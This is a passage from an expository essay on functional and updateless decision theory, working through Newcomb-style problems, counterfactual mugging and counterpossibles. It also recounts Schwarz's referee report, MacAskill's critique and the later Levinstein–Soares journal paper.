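Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are now see-through, and the predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You look, and both are full. CDT and EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. FDT compares two answers to the question of what to do on seeing full boxes, and the answer affects how likely the boxes are to be full:

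One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent following FDT can therefore see a million dollars in the large box and still leave the $1,000, because it calculates that the million would probably not have been there had it chosen otherwise. If the large box is empty, the agent takes the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares noticed that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They attributed this to framing, since the driver has saved your life and cheating her feels like a betrayal. In their paper, dollars stand for everything the agent cares about, so gratitude and honour have no further weight, though readers may find it hard to set them aside. In a comment on Schwarz's post about binding, one reader wondered how much of the case for FDT relies on such simple assumptions about what people value.

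They argue for leaving the $1,000 by pointing to what the other theories recommend in advance. An agent following CDT or EDT, if warned early enough, would sign a binding contract to take only one box. An agent following EDT would also pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million leads it to a choice that makes the million unlikely to be there. Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to lose by getting free information. An agent following FDT needs neither the contract nor the blindfold, since it acts as it would have bound itself to act.

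Following this policy can be expensive. In another of their cases, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent following FDT refuses even after the program has started, because agents known to refuse are rarely blackmailed. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, refusing costs more on average, so the agent pays.

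### Where EDT goes wrong

EDT already takes one box and cooperates with its twin, so FDT needs some advantage over it beyond the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. The traditional example is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. EDT appears to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about one's health. CDT treats the lesion and Newcomb's predictor alike, because neither responds to what you do now. But someone who follows CDT would sign a contract to take one box if offered it before the prediction, and would see no point in a contract never to smoke. According to FDT, the cases differ because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

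Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless called the smoking case "badly confused" and advised philosophers to drop it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. Defenders of EDT also have the "tickle defence", the argument that smokers can feel their own craving and, once they account for it, learn nothing more from smoking about whether they have the lesion.

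The case they preferred comes from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An honest predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has termites, or you will send her money on reading the letter. *UDT1.01* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a version with numbers. The chance of termites is 1 per cent, treating them costs $10,000, and the predictor wants $100. You receive the letter. EDT recommends paying, because if you pay you can be sure that you have no termites. But people who pay get the letter whenever their house is sound, which is 99 per cent of the time:

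Always pay: 0.99 × (−$100) + 0.01 × (−$10,000) = −$199

Never pay: 0.01 × (−$10,000) = −$100

Paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, but an agent that follows EDT will pay even if it knows its own mind perfectly. Agents that follow CDT or FDT refuse.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: $990,000 | Two boxes: $11,000 | One box: $990,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate: $1,000,000 | Defect: $1,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 |
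| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse: −$990,000 | Refuse: −$990,000 | Pay: −$10,990 |
| Transparent boxes | Two boxes: $11,000 | Two boxes: $11,000 | One box: $990,010 |
| Termite letter | Pay: −$199 | Refuse: −$100 | Refuse: −$100 |

The figures are average results for an agent known to follow each rule. They count in FDT's favour only if average results are the right test of rationality, an assumption that Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* identified as the driving intuition of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Yudkowsky and Soares limited the test to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand and not on how it reaches its decision. They said they knew of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

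They also admitted that they could not define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes any agent that acts as a particular follower of FDT would act. Those rewards and punishments depend only on behaviour, but an agent following FDT always loses and one following CDT may win. The game seems rigged against FDT, but they had no general way to convert it into an equivalent game rigged against CDT, which would be the proper comparison. The claim that FDT wins every fair problem therefore rests only on the problems they had tried.

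### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the central example for UDT in *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong in March 2009, before UDT itself existed. Omega, the forum's usual name for an honest and extremely accurate predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails. It asks you for $100, and you will never meet it again. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

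Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

After the toss, paying seems simply to lose $100. The hitchhiker who pays is at least alive because of it, but here the agent would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way. Nesov ended by asking readers whether giving up the money counted as winning.

Agents following CDT or EDT refuse the deal once the coin has landed, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have agreed to it beforehand. TDT had no settled answer. Its formula takes what the agent knows about the rest of the universe as given, and that seems to include how the coin landed. In the August summary, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems.

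Dai's solution was to describe the agent as a program, S, which takes everything the agent remembers and perceives as input and outputs a decision. The world is a larger program that runs S at certain points. When S receives an input, it computes how the world program would run if S returned each possible output for that input, and picks the output with the best average result.

In the mugging, the world program has two equally likely runs, one for heads and one for tails. S's answer to the input "tails" occurs in both. It determines whether S hands over the money on the tails run, and Omega predicts it on the heads run. Suppose S starts with $100. If its answer is to pay, it ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If its answer is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way, so the difference is the same $4,950. S still counts the heads run after receiving the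 input "tails", because its answer affects what happens there.

Dai showed that a program following UDT can learn even though it never discards possibilities. In his example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one by one, and before each draw the program states the probability of red and is scored on its accuracy. Its answer to the input "the first ball was red" affects only the runs in which the first ball was red. In those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best answer is 4/9, the same as ordinary updating gives. UDT differs from ordinary updating when an answer to one observation has effects in situations where the agent never makes that observation.

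The FDT formula gives the same verdict on the mugging. Because the formula does not condition on the observation, heads keeps its probability of one-half when the agent chooses how to respond to "tails". FDT, the successor to TDT, thus adopted the main idea of UDT.

### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Dai's first version of UDT chose an output for the input it had received. In February 2010, Dai found a problem that this version could not solve. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

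Copy 1 asks what follows if it answers A. It might suppose that copy 2 will answer A too, in which case A and B are both worth nothing. Or it might suppose that copy 2 will answer the opposite, so that A and B are both worth $10 and it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

Dai's solution was to have the agent choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. There are four policies here: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two tie for best, so the agent takes whichever comes first in its list. Both copies settle on the same policy, which assigns them different choices. McAllister (2011) stated the procedure formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent calculates the expected utility of each mapping f from inputs to outputs, finds the best one,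 f\*, and on receiving input X returns f\*(X). Since the search for f\* does not depend on X, the agent needs to do it only once.

*UDT1.01* explains the failure of the first version in terms of game theory. It treats the agent in each possible situation as a separate player, with all the players wanting the same thing. They can still get stuck in an equilibrium where no player gains by changing its action alone, even though all of them would gain by changing together. An agent that chooses a policy changes all the players' actions at once.

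The formula for FDT chooses FDT(P, G, x), the response to a single observation, so it has the same weakness as Dai's first version. Yudkowsky and Soares knew this, and explained in two footnotes that they preferred a version in which the agent chooses a policy. They used the simpler one for ease of exposition, since the two versions agree on every problem in the paper and, as far as they could tell, differ only in some problems with several agents. Their preferred version of FDT, like the revised UDT, chooses a policy without discarding possibilities. The two theories differ in how they represent the consequences of a choice. FDT takes a graph as an input, while Dai relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to supply reasonable beliefs about what each output would lead to.

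Choosing policies makes the calculation enormous. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each of ten steps, and has two possible actions at each decision point. By the counting method in *UDT1.01*, it has 1,023 decision points, and the number of possible policies has 308 digits. The agent must also begin with beliefs about how its surroundings would respond to each policy, so the problem statement already contains most of what a learner would normally have to find out. According to *UDT1.01*, earlier research on UDT had mostly stalled at this point.

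### Supposing the impossible

To compare its options, an agent following FDT has to suppose that its decision function returns "one box", and then that it returns "two boxes". The function returns only one of these. It is as impossible for it to return the other, given the same inputs, as it is for 6288 + 1048 not to equal 7336. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a counterpossible.

The standard philosophical account of "what if" questions doesn't help with counterpossibles. On that account, a claim about what would follow from a supposition is true if it holds in the possible worlds most like ours where the supposition is true. An impossible supposition is true in no possible world, so every claim about what would follow from it counts as true. Classical logic has the same problem, since anything follows from a contradiction. The program that took $5 when it could have had $10 shows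 what can happen to an agent that reasons this way about itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible antecedents) the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function that the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved like the substitute, which again means supposing something impossible.

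Yudkowsky and Soares left the problem outside the formula by requiring that someone supply the graph G. For causes this is reasonable, because Pearl had shown how to infer a causal graph from observations and experiments. Nobody had done the same for dependence on mathematical facts, and they described this as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. So whoever writes an example must decide where the arrows go before applying the formula. In their examples, the predictor's guess depends on the decision function and the cancer does not. Those two cases are easy, but the formula does not determine where the arrows should go for a predictor who relies on a rough psychological profile, or for a program that agrees with yours on most inputs.

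They regarded the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They pointed out that mathematicians routinely reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. Both observations are correct, but the mathematicians' method works because nobody has yet found the contradiction. An agent could reason about its own output in the same way only while it didn't know what that output would be, and it would need a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims during that time.

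They also argued that CDT faces a similar problem, since a deterministic agent can perform only one act and CDT requires it to imagine performing others. The two cases are less alike than that suggests. The agent might have acted differently if the past or the laws of nature had been slightly different, so there is a possible situation to describe, whereas a sum has the same result in every possible situation.

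### What philosophers already had

Philosophers had proposed much of this before, usually while discussing promises and plans. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, and that acting on the best disposition is itself rational. This is close to the argument for paying the driver. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which an agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start, even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh. Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript cites McClennen.

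Schwarz places FDT in a family with two other theories. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory recommends the acts that agents who do well are disposed to perform. In 2010 Christopher Meacham discussed his cohesive expected utility theory, which evaluates whole strategies by the agent's initial beliefs and so is very close to the revised UDT that Dai posted the same year. Wolfgang Spohn argued soon afterwards that causal decision theorists should themselves take one box. A less formal precedent came in 2007, when, according to a comment on Nesov's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported on Joshua Von Korff's ideas, which included a version of counterfactual mugging. *Timeline of decision theory* credits Von Korff with a procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still smokes in the lesion case.

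Yudkowsky and Soares described their contribution as a single simple rule for outperforming both CDT and EDT, and did not claim to be the first to notice that an agent could do so. Their new mechanism was a node for the output of the agent's own decision function, in the kind of graph that Pearl had developed for causes. With that node, the same formula covers predictors, copies and promises, without a separate theory of dispositions or resolutions. Dai contributed the idea of treating the agent as a program that other programs can run, which made it natural to ask about inputs the agent never receives.

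Their overview has one sentence on earlier ideas reminiscent of FDT. It lists Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Drescher, Gauthier and Yudkowsky's own manuscript, but not McClennen or Fisher.

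## Why was one paper on functional decision theory rejected and another accepted?

A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, and by January 2019 one of the referees had posted his report online. In May 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective journals in the discipline, published another paper on the theory, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. The two papers share an author and a central unsolved problem, so comparing them gives some idea of why the first was rejected.

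The referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he had recommended major revisions and resubmission. But the authors had already revised the paper once, and the editors of the journal, which he did not name, rejected it. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports. He made an exception because the authors were well known outside universities and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy. He thinks the theory is wrong, but he did not count that against publication, since the journal papers he reads rarely convince him either.

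### Why Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely well, though not perfectly. You will never face such a situation again, so a reputation for refusing would be of no use to you. FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. Schwarz called this advice insane because the blackmailer has already approached you, and you can't change that. He admitted that this was not much of an objection, since he could not prove his view from neutral premises, and Yudkowsky and Soares could not prove theirs either.

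Their main argument was that agents who follow FDT end up better off. Schwarz replied that this depends on which people are compared. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT pay and lose $1, while those who follow FDT refuse and lose everything. Overall, people known to follow FDT may do better, because fewer of them are ever blackmailed. He accepted that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should care about the wider comparison, but he argued that the engineer could instead build a CDT agent with different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, and someone who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

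This is a plausible account of how evolution could have produced people who resist blackmail. But Yudkowsky and Soares asked what an agent should do given the desires it has, and the account does not settle that. Newcomb's problem is also less far-fetched for a program that other people can copy and run.

Schwarz's other case, Procreation, was meant to show FDT doing worse even by its supporters' standards. You are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, though you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's answer were "no children", you might well not exist, so FDT tells you to have them. Schwarz gave no figures, but suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 40 and no life 0. Suppose too that your father followed FDT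 with probability 0.7 and would have had you anyway if he followed anything else:

Have children: 40

Have none: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

FDT therefore recommends children and misery. Someone in your position who follows CDT reasons that they already exist, has no children and gets 100.

A reader commented that the father would have reasoned in the same way about his own father, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children, so the family could never have started. Schwarz answered that he had meant the connection between the generations to be probable, not certain, which removes the contradiction. A defender of FDT can still object that the comparison is unfair, because the follower of CDT benefits from having a father who followed FDT. If each child's father had followed the child's own theory, the follower of CDT would probably never have been born. The two sides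 would then have to agree on which comparison is fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares offered no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz thought that FDT did better in many "fair" problems only if "fair" was defined to suit FDT.

### What he asked the authors to fix

Schwarz thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly situated in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this paper met only the first standard.

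Schwarz's longest complaint was about clarity. In much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to disagree with CDT about what would happen if you took one box. But if the box in front of you is empty, the natural answer in English is that you would get an empty box, and they didn't argue for their answer that you would get a million. In other passages they asked a different question, which was what would happen if FDT's output were "one box". Many causal decision theorists already define the value of an act by what would happen if you did it, so on the first reading FDT would be a version of CDT. That reading also fails for blackmail, where refusing is supposed to be good because of situations in which nobody blackmails you and you have nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised them to keep only the question about FDT's output, and listed the passages they would need to change.

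Schwarz then asked how anyone could answer that question, since it involves supposing the impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, which is a familiar problem, but he also raised two more specific ones. First, an agent that supposes a false output presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which rules that output out. The agent is then certain of some claims while rejecting what follows from them, so its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Second, if supposing a different answer to one problem also changes FDT's answers to others, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

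The worry about probability also counted against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they could easily adapt James Joyce's representation theorem for CDT to FDT. Joyce's proof assumes that an agent's beliefs stay coherent when it supposes an act, and that the act takes place under that supposition. Impossible suppositions seem to break the first assumption. Blackmail breaks the second, because if FDT recommends refusing, the blackmailer probably stays away, so no refusal takes place. Schwarz would have accepted a paper with no representation theorem, but he objected to the claim that one was readily available.

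On earlier work, he noted that FDT closely resembled Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory and David Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentioned neither. (The public preprint does list Gauthier among its precursors, so the version Schwarz read may have differed, or he may have had that particular book in mind.)

Schwarz found the paper's criticism of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares faulted EDT over medical cases like the smoking lesion, but Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that EDT requires an agent to do whatever it is certain it will do, which Schwarz saw no reason to believe. They claimed that CDT makes an agent imagine its body doing one thing while its decision function returns another. Schwarz replied that when you imagine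 taking one box, you imagine having decided to take it. There are many detailed formulations of CDT, but the paper discussed only Judea Pearl's, which Schwarz considered comparatively sketchy.

Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. He put the acceptance rate of highly ranked philosophy journals at under 5 per cent. He thought the journal had rejected this paper mainly because its authors had not presented their ideas as clearly and accurately as they could have, and he denied that it was because they were outsiders or had broken some obscure academic convention. Schwarz was only one referee, and he was not neutral, since he knew of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer. But the authors could have met most of his requests without changing anything that FDT recommends.

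### Replies to Schwarz

LessWrong readers discussed the report in a thread called *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. Some dismissed the blackmail case as impossible because a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who would refuse. But Schwarz had specified an imperfect predictor, and another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent should refuse even a predictor that is imperfect but very reliable.

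A reader called dxu made the more interesting reply that Schwarz had assumed, perhaps without noticing, that how you got into a situation doesn't matter to what you should do in it. In dxu's example, Omega predicts whether you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and pays you $500 if it thinks you would. Nobody plays the game, but the payment depends on how you would play it. Similarly, dxu argued, the "you" facing a blackmailer may be a hypothetical person whose behaviour the blackmailer is predicting. If you refuse, you are probably hypothetical, and the blackmailer will leave the real you alone.

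The chess example is sound, but a follower of CDT can accept it, because it shows only that an outcome can depend on what you would do, not that you should act on that dependence after learning the outcome. Another reader objected that you can wonder whether a computer is running your mind, but not whether you exist. If the blackmailer predicted you by creating a conscious simulation, and you cared about the original person, CDT could also tell you to refuse, because you might be the simulation and your refusal might cause the blackmailer to leave the original alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper had not stated this assumption, so the reader thought it premature to blame philosophers' disagreement on rigidity. In 2020, someone pointed Schwarz to dxu's comment. He replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that he could find no argument in the comment for treating the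 hypothetical version as relevant.

### MacAskill's bomb

Many people in the LessWrong community took FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists did not, and almost none of them had explained why in public. The philosopher Will MacAskill took up the disagreement later in 2019, at Carl Shulman's suggestion. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* described a case he called Bomb.

You must take one of two open boxes. If you take the left box, which contains a bomb, you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left; if she predicted Left, she left it empty. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will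 ever learn what you did or try to predict you again.

FDT recommends taking the left box. Suppose that burning to death would be as bad for you as losing D dollars. Someone whose policy is to take Left meets a bomb only when the predictor errs:

Take Left: average loss of D ÷ 10²⁴

Take Right: average loss of about $100

Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thought any decision theory should respect a principle he proposed called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest payoff if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring. FDT violates this principle.

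Readers noticed that MacAskill did not specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person saw no bomb and you see one, you know that you are not the simulation and that the predictor has made a mistake, so FDT can recommend Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) repairs the case by stipulating that the predictor predicts what you would do on seeing the bomb, and FDT then recommends Left.

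Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind the idea of embedded agency, accepted that result. He judged a policy by its average outcome over all the possibilities in the problem as described, before the agent has seen anything. By that measure, someone who takes Left has made an excellent bet and lost, and the loss doesn't show that the policy was bad. A MIRI employee who had edited "Cheating Death in Damascus" compared the objection to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

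These analogies leave out that you can still take the right-hand box, whereas the gambler can't take the bet back and the passenger can't get off the plane. A defender of FDT needs a reason for keeping to the policy when you know that it has failed and that abandoning it would save you. The MIRI employee acknowledged that giving weight to possibilities you have ruled out needs justification, and that the case for it had not been as compelling as it should be. However, several readers pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, since once you reach the city you know everything that matters. Anyone who thinks self-interest alone can make it rational to pay must therefore reject or limit the principle.

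MacAskill also questioned whether Yudkowsky and Soares were assessing acts or decision procedures. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who wants to win relies on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. In ethics and decision theory, the test of whether an act is right may likewise differ from the procedure a person should follow. CDT and EDT are meant as tests of acts, but most of the arguments for FDT concern which procedure an agent should run. MacAskill suggested applying CDT to both acts and procedures. Defecting against your twin can then be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. He expected the best procedure to program into an AI to be far messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the machine's surroundings and computing power.

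Demski replied that in many of these problems CDT and EDT would recommend switching to FDT for later decisions, whereas FDT would recommend keeping FDT. He took this as a sign that a good theory should give the same verdict on procedures, policies and acts. MacAskill had drawn his distinction so that a theory would not have to do this. A programmer has to choose a procedure and could ignore the separate question of which acts are right, but philosophers writing in a journal were disputing that very question.

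### Which computation is a calculator running?

FDT requires a fact about whether a predictor is running your decision procedure, and MacAskill doubted that there was one. In his example, a foreign calculator is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. If people in that country use the sign as we do, their calculator works out the negative of each answer. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators are doing the same arithmetic in different notation. Nothing in the machines settles which description is correct. A predictor's simulation of you is also a physical process that someone has to interpret, so FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and two on another.

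MacAskill added that if any consistent translation of physical states into computations counts, a physical process runs a great many computations at once. Some part of the US economy might then match your decision procedure, and FDT would require you to choose as if you controlled that part.

One reader answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple rule converts either one's output into the other's, and that FDT requires nothing more. In 2026 another reader, replying to a later critic on LessWrong, worked through a version with programs. In the example, you and your twin run on programming languages that are identical except that capital and lowercase letters are swapped. You can prove that translating a program between them never changes what it does, so if your program cooperates, you can infer that your twin's does too.

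These replies work for the calculators because the translation is simple and fixed in advance, but they don't deal with the economy. A complicated enough translation can match almost any process to any other, and FDT has no rule for how much complexity to allow. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account should not link your choices to the economy, and regarded finding one as a big challenge. But he thought that anyone who believes minds are computations needs the same account to explain which physical systems are conscious.

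In MacAskill's other examples, the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. In one, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor goes by nationality. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, although the case looks much like one with a simulation from the outside. Most defenders accepted this, since taking one box doesn't change a person's nationality. MacAskill replied that the original appeal of taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. He also imagined a series of mechanisms for filling the box, each slightly more like a predictor than the one before. At some point in the series, FDT's recommendation must switch from two boxes to one, and he found it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Readers replied that any rule for choosing the best option has such switching points, as when a traveller changes hotels because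 of a small difference in price. But a traveller can see the prices converge, and FDT has no comparable measure of how far a mechanism depends on your decision.

### The paper that the journal accepted

MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) in March 2017, describing Levinstein as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. Soares and Levinstein prepared an early version for that May's Formal Epistemology Workshop, a meeting for philosophers who use mathematical methods. The journal version (Levinstein and Soares 2020) lists Levinstein first, and the "fatal counterexamples" to CDT and EDT in the original abstract became "counterexamples".

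The anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* begins with an existing dispute among philosophers. Neither EDT nor CDT had won general acceptance, partly because people disagree about Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares therefore looked for cases where they expected less disagreement, and started with one that Gibbard and Harper had made well known.

Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He predicted yesterday where you would be, he is never wrong, and he must keep to his prediction. You survive only if you and he are in different cities, and you value your life at $1,000. Let p be your probability that he will be in Damascus, which should equal your probability that you will stay:

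Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000

Flee: p × $1,000 − $1

If you are 90 per cent sure that you will stay, then under CDT staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. That gives you reason to expect to flee, which makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, and fleeing begins to look worse. In James Joyce's version of CDT, you keep revising your beliefs until the two acts are equally good, which happens when your probability of staying is 0.5005. You may then do either, so you will sometimes pay $1 to die in Aleppo. FDT recommends staying, because Death will be wherever your decision procedure sends you and you may as well keep the dollar.

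In a variant by Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free, but for $1 you can buy a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. If you let the coin choose your city, you have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, which is worth $499 after paying for the coin. Without the coin you are certain to die. Yet under CDT, staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth p × $1,000. One of these is always at least $500, so an agent following CDT never buys the coin.

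Levinstein and Soares allowed that some other version of CDT might avoid that result, so they added a case aimed at all the standard versions. You may now also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If you die there you will talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. The payoffs in dollars are:

| Where you go | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
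| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, you would do better in either city than on Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But you know Death will be where you are, so you will get nothing in either city and $500 on the mountain. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend climbing. The paper uses a version of the termite letter to rule out EDT. In this case, an agent following EDT pays a blackmailer because paying would be good news.

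These cases are more controversial than Levinstein and Soares hoped. Schwarz had told Yudkowsky and Soares that most defenders of CDT would deny that the theory goes wrong in Ahmed's coin case. But a defender of CDT can see which step to dispute, because "Cheating Death in Damascus" follows Joyce's own method to its conclusion.

The paper also addresses a case from Joyce that seems to count against FDT, in which you decide whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. Levinstein and Soares argue that a lesion cannot change the output of a fixed mathematical function, so it must affect people's behaviour by some route that bypasses FDT. In the model they chose, when FDT does control the act, the chance of a lesion is still one in five, so shooting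 is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and FDT shoots.

They conceded that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but attributed this to factors outside FDT's control. Defenders of CDT give much the same explanation for getting only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. If FDT can use that defence too, average results alone can't decide between the theories.

Several differences between the papers match Schwarz's complaints. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action" to separate the two questions he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had treated as one. It sets out CDT as its defenders do, drawing on Lewis, Joyce, Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius. It doesn't claim to have a representation theorem. It cites Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn as forerunners, though not Fisher.

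The choice of cases also made FDT easier to accept. The manuscript leaves out the transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker and ordinary blackmail, so it has no case in which someone following FDT must choose an option they already know will turn out worse. It includes Newcomb's problem, but Levinstein and Soares did not count it as decisive, because intuitions about it are so divided. They mentioned in a note that their favoured version of FDT differs from the paper's in a few more important ways, which they did not discuss.

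"Cheating Death in Damascus", the accepted paper, did not solve the problem of impossible suppositions. It acknowledged that no full theory of them existed and that FDT needed one to succeed, but argued that in its own cases it was clear what depended on what. Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted the same gap in the rejected paper, so the gap alone cannot explain why one was rejected and the other accepted.

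Levinstein knew the literature and what referees expect, and the manuscript reads like the work of someone who did. His university post is less likely to have impressed the referees directly, because the manuscript gave no names and blacked out the references to Dai's and Yudkowsky's work, though anyone who searched for the title could have found the 2017 version. This fits Schwarz's view that presentation mattered more than the authors' identities. But two submissions are not much evidence, especially since they may have gone to different journals and the best journals reject nearly every paper.

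### After publication

Publication persuaded few philosophers to adopt FDT. Levinstein's University of Illinois profile, *Ben Levinstein*, describes him as a proponent of FDT "on some days". In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which at first counted him as the only academic decision theorist to adopt FDT. The blogger then issued a correction saying that Levinstein did not adopt it and that the number was "literally zero". A commenter, who like the blogger offered no survey, objected that many accomplished philosophers now work outside universities, some of them in AI companies, and that a significant share of these accept some form of FDT.

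Philosophers can still discuss a theory that they don't accept. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argued that David Lewis was right to criticize EDT for recommending that people manage the news, but wrong to use Newcomb's problem to show it. One of their reasons was that other theories, including FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory, also recommend taking one box there. They treated FDT as a known alternative, which it had not been when Schwarz wrote his report, although one of them had helped make it known.

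Both papers left open the problem of how to detect FDT's dependencies, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) still named it as the theory's biggest open problem. Six years later, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog raised the same problem with an example of two predictors. One checks whether you have a gene that nearly always goes with taking both boxes. The other simulates you and happens to make the same predictions. The blogger argued that FDT would take both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second, which seems absurd if their predictions never differ. Two readers who replied on LessWrong thought that FDT would take both boxes in both cases. If people who have studied the theory can't agree on what it recommends in a short example, Schwarz had good reason to ask for more detail.

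*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, a post published that July, suggested that the two camps had been working on different subjects. It proposed leaving the word "rational" to the philosophers and treating FDT as a study of what an agent should commit itself to in advance. Someone who has made such a commitment takes the left-hand box in Bomb out of loyalty to an earlier self, and need not claim that burning to death is the rational choice. The post's author did not personally prefer this framing, but thought philosophers would find it easier to accept.

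The same post describes Meacham's as the closest academic theory to FDT and notes that it did not get much traction either. Meacham published it in a philosophy journal in 2010 and had no outsider's reputation to overcome. This suggests that philosophers' resistance had a good deal to do with the idea itself.

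## How did the work fare with economists?

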